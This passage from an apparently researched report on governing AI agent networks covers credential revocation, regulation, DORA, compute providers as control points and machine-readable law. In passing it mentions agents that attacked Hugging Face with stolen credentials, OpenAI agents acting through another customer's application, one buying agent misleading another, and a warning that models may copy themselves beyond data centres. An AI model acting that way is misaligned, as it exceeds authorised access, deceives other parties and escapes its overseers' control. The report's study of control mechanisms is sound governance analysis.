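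4. The sub-agent signs an order and sends it with both credentials. The supplier's system checks every signature up to the company's and confirms that the order is within every limit.
5. The system also checks that neither credential has expired or appears on the issuer's list of revoked credentials.
6. If the buying agent turns out to be faulty, the company has its credential added to the list. Every service that checks the list then rejects the agent, its sub-agent and anything the sub-agent has started, because the revoked credential is part of all their chains.

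The company can therefore cut off sub-agents without knowing how many exist or where they are running. But this only ends their access to services that check the list. If a stray sub-agent can try ten services, and each has a 90% chance of checking the list, the probability that all ten reject it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Expiry times limit the damage at services that verify credentials but do not consult the list. Suppose the sub-agent places an order for €2,280 every five minutes. If its credentials last ten minutes, it can place at most two more orders after the revocation, worth €4,560 in total, compared with up to 288 orders worth €656,640 if they last a day. But a company with 1,000 agents would have to issue 144,000 ten-minute credentials a day, and all its agents would lose access within ten minutes if the signing service failed. Reid and colleagues add that short-lived credentials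 do not suit long-running agents.

The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer for agents. They compare this to the gap that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. Payment networks are further along in their own field. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase. Payment networks can require identification because merchants already depend on them, whereas a voluntary body could not.

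Identification could also expose whistleblowers or help attackers find valuable targets. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold an owner's name and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a legal claim.

No identity scheme proves that an agent is safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and a thief with an agent's secret key would pass every check above until somebody revoked the key.

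### Agents with no common framework

Without reliable identities, it is hard to tell how many independent parties are behind a group of agents. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found more than 1.5 million agents but could establish only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. If agents could rate suppliers, an owner with 88 agents could submit 88 recommendations that appear independent. With verified owners, a rating system could count each owner once.

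A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by restricting what its agents do when they deal with unknown agents. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown agent and outside tool as untrusted, and limiting what the company's own agents can commit to. An agent that only answers questions from a product catalogue can safely deal with almost anyone, but one that signs contracts needs some way to check who the other party is.

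Voluntary standards can help, but only when both parties adopt them. If 60% of agents follow a standard and agents meet at random, both follow it in only 36% of encounters. At 90% adoption, the share is 81%. The real share may be higher because agents that follow the standard can seek each other out, but a malicious agent has no reason to adopt it.

Shared incident reports could help even companies that follow no common standard. Public databases mainly contain failures that have already made the news, while companies find many subtler ones internally and tell nobody. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to reduce the fear of bad publicity. They also suggest that agents could report harmful behaviour by other agents, which would be especially useful where an agent runs on its owner's computer and no cloud company can observe it. Recipients would need to filter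 out false reports, which agents can produce in large numbers.

### What existing rules cover

Laws can apply to companies that would not volunteer, but most of them regulate one developer or one system at a time.

| Rules | Who has duties | Main requirements | Coverage of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | Indirect, through each developer's own framework |
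| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Indirect, as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Indirect, since each audit concerns one developer |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models | Human oversight, risk management, incident reports | Partial, mainly for the most capable models |
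| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms and critical technology providers | Incident reports, contract terms, supervision of providers | Shared services, but not agents' behaviour |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Limits on agents, human accountability, technical controls | Partial, including the flow of data between agents |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, reports that New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any US state.

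These laws would apply to the manufacturer's model provider if it is large enough, but not to the manufacturer, which only uses the model. An audit of the provider could not reveal that the purchasing network's notes file connects all the buying agents. The reporting deadlines are also far too long to help contain a fault that doubles every ten minutes. The reports are more useful for preventing a repeat, if other companies receive the relevant details.

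A deadline also does little while the developer is unaware of the incident, as OpenAI was during the Hugging Face attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California later sued OpenAI, on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety. The case is undecided.

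Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act does not clearly require deployers of high-risk systems to set up every complex oversight measure that providers specify. A provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise, but it has only a general duty to follow the provider's instructions.

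The Act's incident-reporting rules also suit single systems better than networks. Providers must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system or model. When an incident has several causes, as with the spray-booth order, each company might have too little information to establish that link.

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models addresses the problem more directly. It lists collusion and coordination failures between AI systems as possible sources of risk, and requires developers to evaluate their most capable models with tools and other software attached. It also mentions systems for identifying agents and monitoring incidents, but does not require them. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign.

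Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit agents' powers before deployment, require human approval at important points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life and explain users' responsibilities to them. Reid and colleagues draw on it for two controls that directly concern interactions: mapping which data pass between organisations, and labelling data with their origin so that investigators can trace a compromise from agent to agent. A company can choose to follow the framework, but doing so gives it no power over other companies whose agents it deals with.

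### Supervising critical cloud providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses shared infrastructure more directly than the other laws. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers and to include certain terms in those contracts, as PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* explains. Supervisors can use the registers to find providers on which many firms depend. National Law Review's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers* (2025) reports that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025 and placed them under direct oversight. The list has 19 companies, according to *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings* (Sikder, 2026). The list includes AWS, Google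 Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is AI models.

Under Article 35 of the Act, the supervisors can demand information from these providers, inspect them and issue recommendations. If a provider ignores the recommendations, Article 42 allows national authorities, as a last resort, to make financial firms stop using its service. This power would be hard to use against a cloud company that hundreds of banks depend on.

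The first year's reports confirm that shared providers matter. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) reports that 29% began at an outside provider and a similar proportion affected more than one country. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* adds that most incidents did little direct harm to customers and only 10% involved cybersecurity.

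We can't yet tell from these figures whether supervision prevents failures, because there is no earlier year to compare them with and, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes, reporting practices differ across the EU. Microsoft's long email outage happened a year after the company joined the list, but this doesn't prove that supervision failed, since nobody knows how many other outages it prevented.

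If the manufacturer were a bank, DORA would require it to record its dependence on the model provider and the cloud service that provider runs on, and to cover incidents in its contracts. This would help with one part of the purchasing network's problem, but it would not stop one buying agent from misleading another through the notes file. As an ordinary manufacturer, the company has these protections only if it negotiates them.

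### Compute providers as a point of control

Some researchers would give the companies that supply computing power a broader role in regulating AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies could keep records, verify facts about their customers' AI work and help enforce rules. The argument has four premises when applied to networks of agents.

1. Every agent needs computing power to run.
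2. A few companies supply much of that power.
3. These companies can observe enough to recognise dangerous activity.
4. They can stop it by cutting off the customer.

It would follow that governments could control many agents by regulating a few companies.

The first premise is true, but not every agent needs a cloud company. Smaller models already run on ordinary computers, and Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor agents that run locally. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 article in which Anthropic's researchers warned that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. The second premise is stronger for the largest models, which need expensive hardware. AWS and Azure together hold about half of the cloud market.

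The main objection to the third premise is that companies have limited visibility. A compute provider can see which customer is using its processors and how heavily, but often not what the work is for. As Chan and colleagues observe, a company that runs one agent may never see the harm that agent's messages cause to another agent elsewhere. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents used an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud firm Modal, so some of the activity would have appeared to come from that customer.

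A cloud provider could monitor its customers more closely by reading their prompts and outputs, but these may contain medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. Encryption would protect this information but limit what the provider could check. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, so close monitoring could show them what their competitors' customers are doing.

Letting providers cut off customers also risks mistakes and abuse. Suppose a provider hosts 100,000 networks of agents, ten of which are causing serious harm. If its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, an automatic cut-off would stop nine harmful networks and about 100 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones might run hospitals or pay wages. Human review would reduce such mistakes, but the provider would still decide who may operate, perhaps under government pressure or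 in its own commercial interest. Customers would need a quick way to appeal.

A central mechanism for cutting off customers would create a single point of failure. An attacker or a faulty update that triggered it could cut off every customer at once, much as CrowdStrike's security software disabled the computers it was meant to protect. Splitting the mechanism by region and requiring two people to approve a large shutdown would reduce this risk but slow the response.

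The evidence for the fourth premise is stronger where one organisation controls both the agents and the servers, as OpenAI does in its research work. Where different companies control them, an agent could move to another provider, so several providers would have to act together. Compute providers are therefore better suited to keeping basic records and carrying out narrowly defined emergency orders than to supervising everything agents do.

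### Central regulation and polycentric governance

Under polycentric governance, several independent authorities set and enforce rules within the same field. For agents, one body might issue identities, an industry group might share incident reports, and each marketplace might set its own conduct rules. The idea owes much to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. She found that they can protect a shared resource without privatising it or handing it to the state if they have monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations.

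Her successful communities also had clear boundaries, so people knew who belonged and could exclude those who broke the rules. Agents in open environments lack such boundaries. A banned agent may return under another identity unless its credentials can be traced to the same owner, so agents must be identifiable before most other forms of voluntary governance can work.

Central regulation can compel everyone within a government's jurisdiction to take part, but a mistake by the regulator then affects all of them. The regulator also needs enough staff who understand the systems. In late 2025 the European Commission's AI Office had 125 employees, short of its target of 140, and only two of its six units dealt with regulation and safety. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute its hiring difficulties partly to low pay and slow procedures.

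Polycentric governance makes it easier to try different rules and to use the knowledge of people close to the work. A marketplace can change its limits in a day if they prove too strict. But when a fault crosses several platforms, there may be nobody who is able to act. Reid and colleagues found no arrangement for stopping agents across platforms. It is also unclear whether an operator that ordered such a stop would be legally protected from claims over the interruption.

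The two approaches can be combined. A government could require agents that make payments to have a verifiable owner, require companies to report serious incidents, and protect operators that follow an agreed emergency procedure. Competing issuers and industry groups could then run the systems. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise identities for agents, but none has done so. They also expect such systems to be much cheaper to build now than after many agents rely on incompatible ones.

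### A proposal for machine-readable law

Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture in November 2026. They argue that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has access to a service, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorised the agent's action.

Under one proposal, an independent registry would link each AI system and data asset to at least one identified person or company. A machine-readable legal document would state what the system may do. Before each act, software would check it against that document and the legislation and court decisions in force at the time. Revoking the document would end the system's legal authority.

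In the purchasing network, the document might allow orders of up to €5,000 from approved suppliers. A supplier's system could check the agent's owner and authority before accepting an order. Software can apply such a rule exactly, but a duty to take reasonable care is much harder to encode because it depends on the circumstances. A language model could interpret the duty, but it would be another component that could make mistakes, possibly the same ones as the agents it was judging.

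Blycha and colleagues predict that large organisations will need some form of this architecture to deploy agents responsibly. They list empirical validation among the open questions, along with who would govern the registry, how attackers might threaten it and what legislation it would need. They also acknowledge that some participants would remain outside the framework. A company cannot know whether the architecture would prevent enough disputes to justify its cost until a trial compares it with ordinary contracts, signed credentials and logs.
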